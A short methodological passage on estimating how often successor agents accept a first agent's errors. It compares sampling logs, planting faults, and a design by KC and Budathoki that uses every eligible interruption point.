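To get a false accept rate from logs, an evaluator has to sample successful runs too and label every fault in them, including the repaired ones. Planting faults avoids the problem because the experimenter knows the denominator before the run ends. KC and Budathoki's design avoids it by using every eligible interruption point, whether or not the first agent was on course to succeed, but they would still have to label which of the first agent's errors each successor accepted.
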